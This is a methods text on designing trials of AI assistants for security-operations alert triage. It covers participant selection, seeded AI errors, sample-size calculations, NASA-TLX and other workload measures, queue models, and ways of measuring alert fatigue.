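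Another option is to ask analysts for a decision, immediately show them the AI's verdict and let them change their minds. They are supposed to remember the alert, so memory isn't a problem here. But this differs from working with a tool that shows its verdict first. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) report in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that people rely more on an AI when they see its recommendation before forming their own view. Such a tool could therefore perform worse in a SOC than in this kind of trial.

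### Professionals and stand-ins

Professional analysts are expensive and hard to recruit, so many studies use students. Software engineering researchers have the same problem. *The Price of Using Students* (2018) counts 139 professionals among 1,752 participants (8%) in recent experiments in that field. The main risk it describes is that skill can change how much a person gains from a new tool, so an effect measured in students could differ in size or even direction for professionals.

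The evidence for using students is fairly good when they have some training. *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments* (2025) cites a comparison in which students and professionals performed similarly when the technique was new to both. Analysts with a newly installed AI assistant are in a similar position, at least for the first few weeks. *Inferencing into the void* (2018) notes that the task and the setting matter as well as the person, and gives the example of professional poker players who behaved differently in a laboratory.

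Participants' motivation may matter as much as their skill. Ziadeh and Knoche found that only 12 of 41 papers tested the experts the system was meant for. Nine of the studies they compared found automation bias, and five of those nine had paid crowd workers to do tasks they had no stake in. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks like those in their jobs. The crowd workers often had harder tasks too, so motivation may not explain the whole difference. Still, a trial with uninterested participants could overstate the over-reliance that would occur in a SOC.

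The distinction between students and analysts is less clear in security than these comparisons suggest. At the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, 10 to 20 student analysts worked on live alerts alongside two full-time analysts. It is more useful to select participants by their training and experience than by whether they are students. *Toss If Perishable* (2026), a study of SOC training, sought students who resembled entry-level analysts and selected 25 of more than 60 applicants based on technical coursework, certifications, internships or practice in security clubs.

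Rajhans studied 12 analysts and 12 graduate students, and reports that novices put too much trust in explanations written as prose, while professionals preferred more structured ones. An average over all 24 therefore describes neither group well. Researchers can sort participants by experience and then randomise within each level, which also prevents an uneven split of experience between the conditions. In Bono's trial, 16 of the 52 analysts working without AI had less than a year's experience, compared with 11 of the 56 working with it, and he had to correct for this statistically.

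Even experienced analysts lack local knowledge when the alerts come from another organisation. An outsider can't know that students at a certain university often set up tunnels, or when a customer's backups run. If the AI has that information and the participants don't, the trial will overstate the AI's value. If neither has it, both will look worse than they would in their own SOC.

### Pay, time and training

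Participants in a trial lose nothing by missing an attack unless the researchers attach a consequence to it. Bono gave four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. Each queue held five malicious emails and 20 harmless ones, so an analyst would have scored 20 of 40 points by either escalating everything or closing everything. He then multiplied each analyst's percentile rank for accuracy by their rank for speed, and paid from $35 for a good-faith effort to $85 for the top tenth. Speed counted as much as accuracy, which suits a study of productivity but may push people towards accepting the AI's verdict.

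Laboratory decisions are usually much faster than real ones. Participants in Rajhans's study took about 20 seconds per alert, and those in *ContextBuddy* took two to three minutes. The university tickets worked by hand took 13 to 18 minutes each. Most of the difference is probably time spent searching for evidence, since a laboratory study normally presents it on one screen. Such a study can't measure the time an AI saves by doing the searching, which may be the AI's main benefit.

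Researchers also have to decide whether to set a time limit for analysts. Without one, unaided analysts can compensate by working longer, so the AI's benefit may appear in the time taken rather than in accuracy. With a limit, the benefit may appear as fewer unopened alerts. Either design can work if researchers record both the time taken and the number of unopened alerts.

Analysts in the AI group may be using the tool for the first time, whereas the unaided group already knows how to work without it. Practice reduces this imbalance, and *ContextBuddy* allowed 30 minutes for it, considerably more than Chowdhury and Tanvir planned. Bono also told analysts that 80% of the AI's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which was true of the queue they were about to see. Analysts in a SOC rarely get such a clear statement and have to learn the AI's accuracy from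 experience, so his results apply to people who have been told it in advance.

### Alerts and ground truth

To score analysts' decisions, researchers need to know which alerts were attacks, and one way to find out is to ask experts. Bono's graders examined 93 reported emails in depth and found 11 malicious, and two senior analysts checked the labels for Rajhans. The experts should judge each alert without seeing the AI's verdict, and independently of one another so that researchers can report how often the experts disagreed. Discarding the alerts they disagree on makes scoring easier but removes the cases where analysts most need help.

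Some studies have evidence that doesn't depend on judgement. The test set in *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* contained 20 cancers, all confirmed by biopsy. In security, the nearest equivalents are a forensic investigation and an attack that the researchers launched themselves. In *SAIBERSOC*, Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020) built a tool that assembles recorded attack traffic, adapts it to the organisation's network and injects it at a chosen time. The SOC's own detection rules then raise the alerts, and the tool compares the analysts' reports with what it injected. They tried it with 124 students on a university's real SOC equipment. The labels are certain for the injected attacks but not for the background traffic, where an escalation that looks like a false positive might be a real intrusion.

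Researchers can also write the alerts themselves. *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) provides 73 "impossible travel" alerts and a free web application for running experiments with them. Each alert gives two cities, the successful and failed logins from each, the type of internet provider, the time between logins and the likelihood that the user was on a VPN (a service that can make a user appear to be elsewhere). The alerts are modeled on real ones from a university where Roden had worked as a security analyst. The paper reports 30 true alerts and 43 false ones, but its counts by scenario add up to 25 and 48, so anyone reusing the set should check the labels.

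In one alert, the same account logged in from Miami and London within 54 minutes. The Miami connection came through a mobile carrier and the London one through an ordinary internet provider. The alert is false because the user is in London and their phone is still connecting through its home network. Participants can work this out from a "Security Playbook", which gives typical travel times and explains roaming phones and VPNs. The playbook replaces the local knowledge a working analyst would have.

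The application assigns participants to groups, asks about their experience, and gives them five practice alerts with explanations. It then records when they open each alert and whether they escalate it, and ends with the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. Roden and Layman used it for an experiment on false alarm rates with 51 people. A study of AI assistance would have to add the AI's verdicts, and the results would cover only one simple type of alert.

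They also checked the quality of the alerts, which few triage studies do. An alert's difficulty index is the share of participants who judged it correctly. It averaged 0.75 in one group and 0.76 in the other. An alert's discrimination index is the share of the top 27% of participants by total score who judged it correctly, minus the share of the bottom 27% who did. Alerts that everyone gets right can't reveal any benefit from AI. A negative discrimination index suggests that an alert is misleading or has the wrong label.

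Four of the roaming-phone alerts were too hard for one group, possibly because the playbook mentions roaming only near the end. If an AI had explained roaming to some participants, it would have seemed to improve their triage when it had only repeated an instruction they missed. A pilot with a few people can catch such alerts early.

The next choice is what share of the alerts should be attacks. Few participants would see any attacks if a study used the rate Yang and colleagues measured, so almost every laboratory study raises the base rate. Cancers made up 10% of the mammography test set. About 12% of the emails in Bono's sample were malicious, and he raised that to 20%. A higher rate makes recall measurable but also keeps people attentive, so their recall will probably be lower in a real queue. Researchers also need to recalculate precision for the real base rate.

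A partial remedy is to use a longer queue with fewer attacks. If 2% of alerts are attacks, a queue needs 250 alerts to include five attacks. Reviewing them takes about 80 minutes at 20 seconds per alert, but more than 12 hours at three minutes per alert. Researchers with enough resources can run the study at two base rates to see whether the AI's benefit shrinks as attacks become rarer.

### Seeding errors

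The AI in Bono's trial judged all 93 emails correctly, which would have made the trial useless for studying reliance, because analysts had no wrong verdicts to follow. The perfect score is also weak evidence of the AI's accuracy. A model with a recall of 80%, close to what Microsoft had measured on larger samples, would catch all 11 malicious emails about one time in twelve by chance.

Bono therefore seeded errors. He took malicious emails that the AI had caught, changed the verdict to "not malicious", and replaced the explanation with a generic one from a similar harmless email. For a message impersonating Microsoft 365, he used the explanation from a real Microsoft 365 message. He made sure that no detail in the explanation obviously contradicted the email. This produced ten false negatives, and the reverse procedure produced five false positives. Among the 25 emails, each analyst received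 one false negative and one false positive.

The unaided group has to judge the same emails without the AI's verdict. Otherwise, the researchers can't tell whether analysts missed an attack because they trusted the AI or because the attack was hard to spot.

Analysts may catch seeded errors more easily than the AI's real mistakes. An AI tends to fail on difficult cases, which people may also find difficult, but Bono's seeded false negatives were emails that the AI had recognised as malicious. A generic explanation may also be less convincing than one the AI wrote for its own mistake. Where a large set of past verdicts exists, it is better to collect real errors from it and include more of them than would occur by chance.

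Too many seeded errors could lead analysts to distrust the AI during the trial, while too few leave little to measure. One false "not malicious" verdict in 20 is far more than most analysts would meet in a queue where attacks are rare. Because researchers set the AI's accuracy when they seed errors, the AI-alone group must use the AI's original verdicts. To predict joint recall, researchers can measure how often analysts confirm the AI's hits and catch its misses, then combine those rates with the model's real recall in the formula given earlier.

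### How many decisions are enough

The number of decisions a study needs depends mostly on the size of the difference it is looking for. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (80% power). To compare two proportions, p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, each group needs

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

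independent observations. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

In Bono's trial, unaided analysts missed 17% of the emails used for seeded false negatives, and analysts who saw the false verdict missed 46%. For this difference of 0.29, the bracketed term is 1.81. Dividing its square, 3.29, by 0.29² gives about 39 observations per group. Bono's trial had enough, with more than 50 analysts per group and one such email for each analyst.

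Telling a recall of 80% from one of 83% is much harder. The bracket is 1.54, and dividing its square by 0.03² gives roughly 2,600 attacks per group, since only attacks count towards recall. With five malicious emails per analyst, each group would need more than 500 analysts. If only 0.01% of alerts were attacks, each group would need about 26 million alerts.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims. Using this level raises the two figures to about 67 and 4,460.

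All these numbers assume independent observations, but repeated decisions by one analyst are not independent. A careful analyst tends to be right more often than a careless one, so the twentieth decision by the same person adds less information than the first decision by someone new. If each analyst judges m attacks and the correlation between their results is ρ, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many decisions. With 20 attacks each and a correlation of 0.1, that is 2.9 times as many, so comparing 80% with 83% requires about 7,600 decisions per group, from 380 analysts instead of 130. A within-subject design would need fewer, because each analyst's skill affects both sides of the comparison.

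Alerts cause the same problem. If 50 analysts judge the same ten attacks, the study has 500 decisions but only ten attacks, and one unusually misleading email can shift the result.

A mixed-effects model takes both into account. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct decision are

a + b × AI + (analyst) + (alert)

where AI is 1 if the analyst had the AI's help and 0 otherwise, and b is the effect of that help. The model treats each analyst's skill and each alert's difficulty as random draws from a wider population and estimates how much they vary. It then reports more uncertainty about b than a test that counts every decision as independent. Researchers can also let the AI's effect differ between analysts and between alerts. They usually should, because an AI that helps with phishing may do nothing for an odd login.

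With only ten attacks, the model's estimate for new attacks will stay uncertain however many analysts take part. A simpler method is to calculate one score per analyst and compare the scores. This accounts for repeated decisions by the same analyst, but the results apply only to the alerts in the test set.

### What to fix before collecting data

Researchers who choose their measures after seeing the results can nearly always find one that favours the AI. They should write down the following beforehand, preferably in a public registration:

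- The primary outcome, meaning the single measure that decides whether the AI helped, such as the share of attacks missed. Chowdhury and Tanvir list missed attacks, false positives and a combined cost as primary outcomes, which leaves open what to conclude if they disagree.
- The harm margin, meaning the largest loss of recall that the SOC would accept in return for saved time. Bono suggests 3 percentage points. If recall is really 80% in both groups, ruling out a loss of that size takes about 2,800 independent attack decisions per group, while a margin of 10 points takes about 250. A smaller trial that finds "no significant difference" has not shown that the AI is harmless.
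- The exclusion rules. Bono dropped 13 responses with scores below 40%, which he considered worse than guessing, and says that this didn't change his overall findings. Low scores may come from people who weren't trying, but also from people whom the AI misled. It is safer to exclude participants for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as finishing impossibly fast, and to report the results with and without them.
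- The version of the AI, the planned number of analysts and alerts, and the statistical model, including which effects may vary between analysts and between alerts.

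## Measuring workload

A vendor that promises to reduce analysts' workload may mean less time spent on alerts, fewer alerts waiting in the queue, or less mental effort. An assistant that drafts whole investigations may save time but leave the analyst with one hard judgement after another, and a filter can empty the queue by closing alerts that nobody has read. A trial therefore needs to measure time, queue length and mental effort separately.

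### Minutes of work

The easiest record of time to collect is the ticketing system's log of when an analyst claimed and closed each ticket, but the time between the two includes lunch breaks and work on other tickets. Activity logs from the SIEM and the browser are closer to the time worked, but they omit phone calls to a machine's owner and time spent thinking. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by having analysts work on one ticket at a time, although analysts don't work that way on real shifts.

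Work can also shift from one person to another. If Tier 1 analysts escalate more readily because the AI advises it, they spend less time on alerts and Tier 2 analysts spend more. The total should include the time Tier 2 spends on the extra escalations and the time staff spend maintaining the AI and auditing the alerts it closes.

Counting alerts instead of minutes usually overstates the time an AI saves, because the AI tends to remove the easy alerts first. Suppose a shift brings 80 easy alerts that take 2 minutes each and 20 hard ones that take 15 minutes each, for a total of 460 minutes. A filter that removes 60 easy alerts cuts the number of alerts by 60% but saves only 120 minutes, or 26% of the time.

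The mean time per alert rises from 4.6 to 8.5 minutes, even though analysts work exactly as fast as before. A manager who watched only the mean would think they had slowed down. The median is also misleading. Before the filter, the median alert takes 2 minutes, yet hard alerts take up 65% of the working time. It is safer to report total minutes and to compare the time per alert separately for each type of alert.

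### The queue

At fixed times, SOCs can record how many alerts are waiting and how old the oldest is. They can also record how long each alert takes from arrival to decision. A short queue is a good sign only if analysts shortened it by deciding alerts. It can also shrink because someone closed a thousand old alerts in bulk or a filter hid them, so the log should show how each alert left the queue.

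A simple model shows how handling time affects waiting. One analyst takes alerts in order of arrival. Alerts arrive at random, λ per hour on average, and the analyst can finish μ per hour on average, with handling times that also vary at random (following an exponential distribution). As long as μ is larger than λ, the mean time an alert spends in the system, including both waiting and handling, is

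1 ÷ (μ − λ) hours.

Multiplying this by λ gives the mean number of alerts in the system.

| | Alerts per hour | Minutes per alert | Share of time the analyst is busy | Mean alerts in the system | Mean minutes in the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 5.4 | 10 | 90% | 9 | 100 |
| With the AI | 5.4 | 8 | 72% | 2.6 | 29 |
| With the AI and more alerts | 6.75 | 8 | 90% | 9 | 80 |

The AI cuts the time spent handling an alert by 20%, from 10 minutes to 8, but the alert's total time in the system falls by 71%. The analyst receives 5.4 alerts an hour and can finish 6 at 10 minutes each, which leaves capacity to clear only 0.6 an hour from a backlog. At 8 minutes each, that spare capacity rises to 2.1 an hour. Reporting only the 71% drop would make a modest saving in handling time look dramatic.

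The saving can also disappear if a SOC uses its spare capacity to connect more log sources, switch on rules that used to be too noisy, or take on another customer. If arrivals rise to 6.75 an hour, the analyst is again busy for 54 minutes of every hour, with nine alerts in the system. The analyst would probably say that the AI has not reduced their workload. The SOC now handles 25% more alerts with the same staff, but this is only useful if the extra alerts include attacks. Some trials therefore count true positives per analyst minute.

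Analysts may spend the two minutes saved looking deeper into each alert. Handling time would then return to 10 minutes and time in the system to 100, so neither measure would show any benefit, even if decisions had improved.

Real queues are less regular than the one in this model. Alerts arrive in bursts (the intruder that Yang and colleagues traced set off about 1,100), and several analysts share the queue and take severe alerts first. The model's exact times won't apply to a SOC, but waits in real queues also grow steeply as analysts approach full capacity. Anyone comparing a SOC before and after it adopts AI should record the number and type of incoming alerts and the staffing hours along with the waits.

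### Time spent checking the AI

An analyst with an AI assistant waits for its draft, reads it, checks the evidence, and sometimes corrects the draft or starts again. It helps to log these steps separately. Waiting counts as work only if the analyst can't do anything else in the meantime.

The average time per alert with the AI is *v* + *q* × *m*, where *v* is the average time an analyst spends checking a draft, *q* is the share of drafts they reject and redo by hand, and *m* is the time an alert takes by hand. Suppose an alert takes 14 minutes by hand and a draft takes 6 minutes to check. If analysts accept every draft, they save 57% of their time. If they redo a quarter of the drafts, the average is 9.5 minutes and they save 32%. If they redo more than 57%, they spend more time than they would without the AI. The formula is approximate, because analysts can often reuse the log searches from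 a rejected draft, which makes redoing it quicker, and they may reject more drafts on hard alerts, which take longest by hand.

The timing study by Banstola and colleagues shows how much the design can affect such figures. Two researchers worked each of its eight tickets twice, once by hand and once with the AI, and alternated which came first. The manual work took 105 minutes in total and the assisted work 68, a saving of 36% (the paper gives about 40%). The AI appeared to save 56% when the manual pass came first, but only 4% when the manual pass came second, because the researchers already knew the ticket by then.

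Looking only at the first pass on each ticket removes this effect. Those passes averaged 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the AI, a saving of 37%, though this compares different tickets. A saving of about a third seems a fair estimate for these two people, but they had built the tool, and other analysts might need longer to check its work. The published times are totals for each ticket and don't show how much time was spent checking.

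One ticket took longer with the AI (14 minutes 47 seconds) than by hand (10 minutes 21 seconds). Basic decoders could not read its network traffic, so the analyst had to work out how to decode it. The manual pass came second and went faster because the analyst already knew how. Banstola and colleagues reasonably attribute the difference to the order rather than the AI, but the same reasoning applies to the four tickets where the order favoured the AI.

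A fall in checking time is hard to interpret by itself. If analysts used to spend six minutes on a draft and now spend one, the drafts may have become clearer, or the analysts may have started to skip the review. Researchers can tell which by testing whether analysts still catch seeded errors.

Time is also a poor measure of effort. Ndichu and colleagues recommend recording both the change in investigation time and NASA-TLX scores in studies of LLM assistants. Banstola and colleagues conclude that their assistant reduces effort as well as time, but they measured only time. Analysts could find six minutes of checking the assistant's reasoning more tiring than fourteen minutes of familiar look-ups.

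### NASA-TLX

The usual way to measure mental effort is to ask the person who made it. NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index, is the most widely used questionnaire for this purpose. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, drew on ratings of ten workload-related factors from 16 experiments, which ranged from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulations. The final questionnaire has six scales, which NASA's manual defines roughly as follows:

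- Mental demand: how much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task required.
- Physical demand: how much physical activity it required.
- Temporal demand: how much time pressure the person felt from the pace of the task.
- Performance: how successful the person thinks they were, and how satisfied they are with that.
- Effort: how hard they had to work, mentally and physically, to perform at that level.
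- Frustration: how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed or annoyed they felt.

People mark each rating on a line with 20 equal intervals, and the software converts the mark to a number from 0 to 100. Five of the lines run from low to high and the performance line runs from good to poor, so a higher number on any line means more workload.

In the full version, people also compare the scales in pairs. Six scales make 15 pairs, and for each pair the person chooses the one that contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they chose it, from 0 to 5, and the weights add up to 15. Suppose an analyst finishes a block of alerts and gives these answers:

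| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Effort | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Temporal demand | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Performance | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 310 | 15 | 1,000 |

The weighted score is 1,000 ÷ 15, or 66.7. The raw score is the unweighted average, 310 ÷ 6, or 51.7. The same ratings give scores 15 points apart, so researchers have to state which one they report. Some drop the physical scale for desk work, which would raise this raw score to 60.

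According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), using the raw score is now common practice because the weighting takes time and its benefit is unclear. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, Hart (2006) reviewed 550 studies, 29 of which compared the raw and weighted scores. Some found the raw score more sensitive to changes in the task, some found it less sensitive, and some found no difference. Hart concluded that "it seems you can take your pick."

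Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, defend the weights because these show what the load consisted of for each person. They had people fill in one version of the questionnaire after a short task, then used NASA-TLX to rate the questionnaire itself. The full version took a median of 156 seconds and had a median frustration rating of 70, compared with 81 seconds and 40 for the short one. For the original task, those who completed the full version had a weighted score of 65.3 and a raw score of 51.8, a gap similar to the one in the example above. Only 20 people finished the study, so the times are a rough guide.

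*Weight watchers* criticizes the paired comparisons because nobody can directly mark two scales as equally important. A single forced choice usually distorts the score only slightly, because reversing it moves the score by a fifteenth of the difference between the two ratings. In the example, preferring effort to mental demand would lower the score from 66.7 to 66.0.

Weights are a bigger problem when an AI changes what analysts do. NASA's manual allows one set of weights for different versions of the same task, but not for tasks as different as tracking a target and searching one's memory. Checking an AI's draft may differ enough from searching logs to need its own weights. The overall score could then change between conditions even if every rating stayed the same. For a trial in which analysts rate their workload after each block of alerts, the raw score and the six separate ratings are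 probably better than the weighted score.

Analysts can rate their workload after an investigation instead of stopping in the middle of it. The manual cites two simulation studies in which people rated a task while watching a replay of it, and their ratings closely matched those they had given at the time. In a SOC, a screen recording could serve as the replay.

### Objections to the questionnaire

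The most basic criticism is that researchers don't agree on what mental workload is. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found 68 definitions. Some refer to the demands of the task, others to a person's effort, and others to their performance. If workload is a real state that several instruments can detect, their readings should rise and fall together, but in several studies they have not. In their own experiment on computer tasks, Babaei and colleagues found little evidence that NASA-TLX agreed with a second questionnaire or detected the differences they were looking for.

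Hart concedes that workload is hard to define and that ratings often diverge from performance, but she considers this a reason to measure both. A person can perform a difficult task well yet have to put in an unacceptable amount of effort. Monitoring can also feel very demanding when hardly anything happens, because it is boring. An AI triage assistant that does the searching may leave the analyst to watch for its rare mistakes. Minutes and alert counts would then both fall, and only a measure of effort could show that the job had become more tiring.

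Critics also disagree about whether the six scales belong together. Some say the scales are too closely correlated to be worth separating. Hart replies that they all measure aspects of the same thing. Helton, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, cite research suggesting that the scales may not form a single measure of workload. They replace Frustration and Performance with scales for emotional demand and the demand of monitoring one's own performance.

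The Performance scale is a particular problem in studies of AI assistance. An analyst who accepts a wrong verdict without noticing will probably believe they did well. If their performance rating improves from 40 to 10, the raw score falls by 5 points, and the AI's mistake appears as a reduction in workload. The scale's direction also confuses people, as NASA acknowledges in its instructions. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo suspect this explains the wide spread of performance ratings in their study, and recommend keeping the definitions on the screen.

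Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, question whether the overall score is mathematically meaningful. Averaging the six scales assumes that the step from 20 to 30 represents as much load as the step from 70 to 80, and that a point of frustration represents as much load as a point of time pressure. Raters may not use the scales that way. Analysing each scale separately, with methods that use only the order of the ratings, avoids both assumptions. But six tests create six chances of a false finding, so only one scale should be the primary outcome, and mental demand is the obvious candidate for triage.

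Other complaints concern how people use the questionnaire. Taylor's *Tipping the Scales* lists the lack of a standard scale design and inconsistent rounding. A trial can fix both by giving everyone the same form. HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) lists a test of validity in the 1986 NASA document but none of reliability, although Hart notes that independent researchers have since examined reliability. She also warns that a hard task can affect the rating of the next one, which is another reason to vary the order of conditions in a trial where analysts work both with and without AI.

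Hart does not expect researchers to soon establish a "redline", a score above which workload is too high in any job. A manager therefore can't conclude from a score of 52 that analysts are overloaded. The score is useful mainly for comparison with the same analysts' scores under another condition.

*Synthetic TLX* proposes forecasting the scores with simulated agents before any person attempts the task. Designers could use these forecasts to discard a clumsy interface early. The forecasts can't replace analysts' ratings in a trial, which is meant to measure how hard the analysts found the work.

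### The Cyber Operations Stress Survey

NASA-TLX doesn't measure how people felt before they started, so an analyst who arrives exhausted may rate an easy shift as hard. Dykstra and Paul's *Cyber Operations Stress Survey (COSS)* addresses this with a two-page form for security staff. Before an operation, staff rate their current frustration and rate their fatigue on a scale that the US Air Force developed for pilots. Afterwards they rate both again and answer the other five NASA-TLX questions. Researchers can add questions about local conditions, such as how well the team worked together.

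Dykstra and Paul tested the survey at four sites of the US National Security Agency, where 126 operators completed 361 surveys. Operations lasted 5.1 hours on average. From start to finish, fatigue rose by 16% and frustration by 12%. The mean raw TLX score was 44.6. According to Paul and Dykstra's later slides, *Understanding Cognitive Stress in Tactical Cyber Operations*, fatigue and frustration begin to compound after five hours. The slides also report that operators keep performing, so a study that measured only their results would have missed the strain.

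These operators carried out time-critical operations on networks, whereas Dykstra and Paul say defensive work in a SOC usually involves no serious time pressure. The form therefore suits SOC analysts better than the operators' numbers do. Comparisons with other security studies are also unreliable. Dykstra and Paul write that an earlier study found workload rising from triage to escalation, but the raw scores they quote from it fall from 51.9 for triage to 40.0 for escalation.

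The results also support the doubts about the Performance scale. Mental demand and effort were strongly correlated (0.69), but performance was barely correlated with either. Dykstra and Paul suggest that operators for whom failure is not an option rate their performance differently.

A high performance rating on the form means success, the opposite of what it means in NASA's version, so researchers who reuse the form have to reverse that rating before averaging. They should also correct the question about tiredness on the page for after the operation, which still has the wording "before the operation".

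The survey would suit a SOC that is about to introduce an AI. Dykstra and Paul timed their data collection partly to have a baseline before a reorganisation, and a SOC could collect its own baseline over a few weeks of shifts before introducing the AI. Operators at the first site doubted that the survey would change anything, but took part more readily once they had seen the first results, which led to changes in policy.

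### Secondary tasks, eyes and hearts

Questionnaires depend on what people notice and are willing to report. A secondary task avoids this by measuring spare capacity. For example, while triaging alerts, the analyst might press a key whenever a tone sounds. If the analyst responds more slowly or misses more tones with the AI than without it, the assisted work is probably taking up more attention.

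The choice of secondary task affects the workload measurement. Babaei and colleagues describe multiple resource theory, which holds that two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same mental resource. A driver can listen to directions more easily than read them, because driving already occupies the eyes. Triage is mostly reading, so a task that uses a tone may reveal less of the load than a second visual task would, but the visual task would interfere more with triage. Either one could cause an analyst to miss a real attack, so secondary tasks belong in a laboratory, not on a live shift.

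Eye and heart measures don't interrupt the work. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, and the interval between heartbeats tends to vary less. But pupils also react to screen brightness, and heart measures are affected by coffee, movement and worry. An AI panel with a white background could shrink analysts' pupils and make it look as if the AI had reduced their effort. Researchers have to match the brightness of the interfaces and record each analyst's pupil size and heartbeat at rest before comparing conditions.

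Dykstra and Paul suggest measuring heart rate and eye movement in future research on security operators, because sensors can record them without any action by the operator. Their four studies used neither measure, so they don't show whether such readings would match the survey scores. A SOC study could check this in a pilot by giving analysts alerts of known difficulty, without any AI. If a sensor's readings don't differ between the 2-minute and 15-minute alerts, they are unlikely to show an AI assistant's effect on workload.

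## Measuring alert fatigue

Workload alone doesn't show whether analysts are still paying attention. People use "alert fatigue" for three different problems. An analyst seven hours into a shift may be tired. One who has closed 200 alerts from the same noisy rule may no longer read them. Another may be rested and careful but overlook an attack because attacks are so rare. A break should help the tired analyst, and a better detection rule should help the one who has stopped reading. These fixes may not help the analyst who rarely sees an attack, so a SOC needs to know which problem it has.

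### Telling the three problems apart

Each problem should leave its own pattern in the data:

| | Tiredness | Learned disregard | Rare targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives it | Hours since the last rest | Past false alarms from the same rule or tool | A low share of attacks among recent alerts |
| Where errors appear | On all kinds of alert, in both directions | On real attacks that the noisy rule reports | On real attacks from any rule |
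| What the activity log shows | Slower or more erratic work | Alerts closed with the evidence unopened | Evidence opened but the attack not recognised |
| Effect of a break | Performance recovers | Little change | Little change |

These are expectations, and real data will be messier. Learned disregard and rarity are especially hard to separate, because raising the share of alerts that are false lowers the share that are attacks by the same amount.

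One way around this is to vary how accurate each rule is while keeping the overall share of attacks in the queue the same. Suppose two rules each supply half the alerts, and 10% of all alerts are attacks. For one group of analysts, both rules are right 10% of the time. For the other group, rule A is right 18% of the time and rule B only 2%. If analysts in the second group miss more of rule B's attacks than the first group does, they are reacting to that rule's record rather than to the whole queue. Researchers can then check the log to see whether those analysts looked at the evidence before closing the alerts they missed.

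Time per alert is a poor measure of how often analysts disregard alerts, because distrust can make them slower or faster, depending on how much evidence they have. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden review experiments in which researchers told operators that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The operators responded to roughly that share of alarms. An analyst who did the same with a rule that is right 1% of the time, choosing at random which alerts to act on, would catch 1% of the attacks it flagged. But operators who could check an unreliable alarm often took longer over it, while those who could not tended to obey every alarm or ignore them all.

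According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts cope with long runs of uninformative alerts by writing blanket rules to suppress them, skimming by severity, or relying too heavily on the tool's severity score. A SOC can look for these habits in its logs, for instance by counting new suppression rules and the low-severity alerts that analysts close unopened.

### Formal measures and their weak points

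The survey by Ndichu and colleagues turns alert fatigue into quantities that a SOC can calculate. The first is the uninvestigated rate:

uninvestigated rate = alerts that receive no decision ÷ all alerts

Another is the fall in decision quality since the start of the shift:

ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t)

Here Q(t) is the analyst's accuracy after t hours. The survey adds the analyst's false positive rate. It defines alert fatigue as at least one of the three exceeding a tolerance that the SOC sets, and severe cases often involve all three.

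The uninvestigated rate also rises when two analysts are off sick, even if no one at work is fatigued. Taken literally, the formula counts alerts closed by an AI as uninvestigated, because no analyst decided on them. A SOC that automates half its closures would then appear to have severe alert fatigue, so it makes more sense to count those closures separately.

Using accuracy for Q(t) causes more trouble, because accuracy can rise while an analyst misses more attacks. Suppose 10% of the alerts in an analyst's queue are attacks. In the first hour, the analyst catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly escalates 20% of the harmless alerts, for an accuracy of 81%. By the sixth hour, the analyst closes nearly everything, catching 40% of the attacks and escalating 2% of the harmless alerts, for an accuracy of 92%. ΔQ is −11 points, which looks like an improvement, and the false positive rate has improved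 too. But the analyst now misses six times as many attacks. Researchers can avoid this problem by calculating the fall in accuracy separately for attacks and for harmless alerts.

The survey's evidence that decision quality falls under a stream of false alarms comes from analysts' own impressions and practitioners' reports. These are a reason to measure the decline, but they don't show how large it is.

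### Estimating the fall during a session

To measure a fall in accuracy, researchers need alerts with known answers throughout the session. Suppose 40 analysts each work for four hours on 60 alerts an hour, and five alerts in each hour are known attacks. The researchers also need known harmless alerts in every hour, to see whether analysts raise more false alarms as well as miss more attacks. They spread the known alerts evenly across the session but vary the exact positions, because an analyst who notices an attack every twelfth alert will start to expect it.

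They then divide the known alerts into four sets of similar difficulty and rotate them so that, in each hour, a quarter of the analysts see each set. If everyone received the hardest set last, recall would drop in the final hour even without fatigue.

With 40 analysts, each hour yields 200 decisions on attacks, or five per analyst. If recall falls from 85% in the first hour to 75% in the last, the 95% confidence interval for that 10-point drop is roughly 2 to 18 points, assuming the decisions are independent. The method is nearly useless for a single analyst, because one more miss in an hour lowers that hour's recall by 20 points.

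People get better at an unfamiliar task in the first part of a session, which can hide a decline from fatigue that has already begun. Analysts should therefore practise until their speed and accuracy level off before fatigue is measured. Q(0) has to be an average over the first hour or so, because a single instant is not enough to estimate accuracy.

A fall over time still doesn't prove tiredness, because the analysts have also seen more false alarms by the end. The researchers can give half the analysts a break before the last hour. If those analysts recover and the others don't, tiredness is the more likely cause. Ratings of tiredness before and after the session, like those in the survey for security operators described earlier, would add to the evidence.

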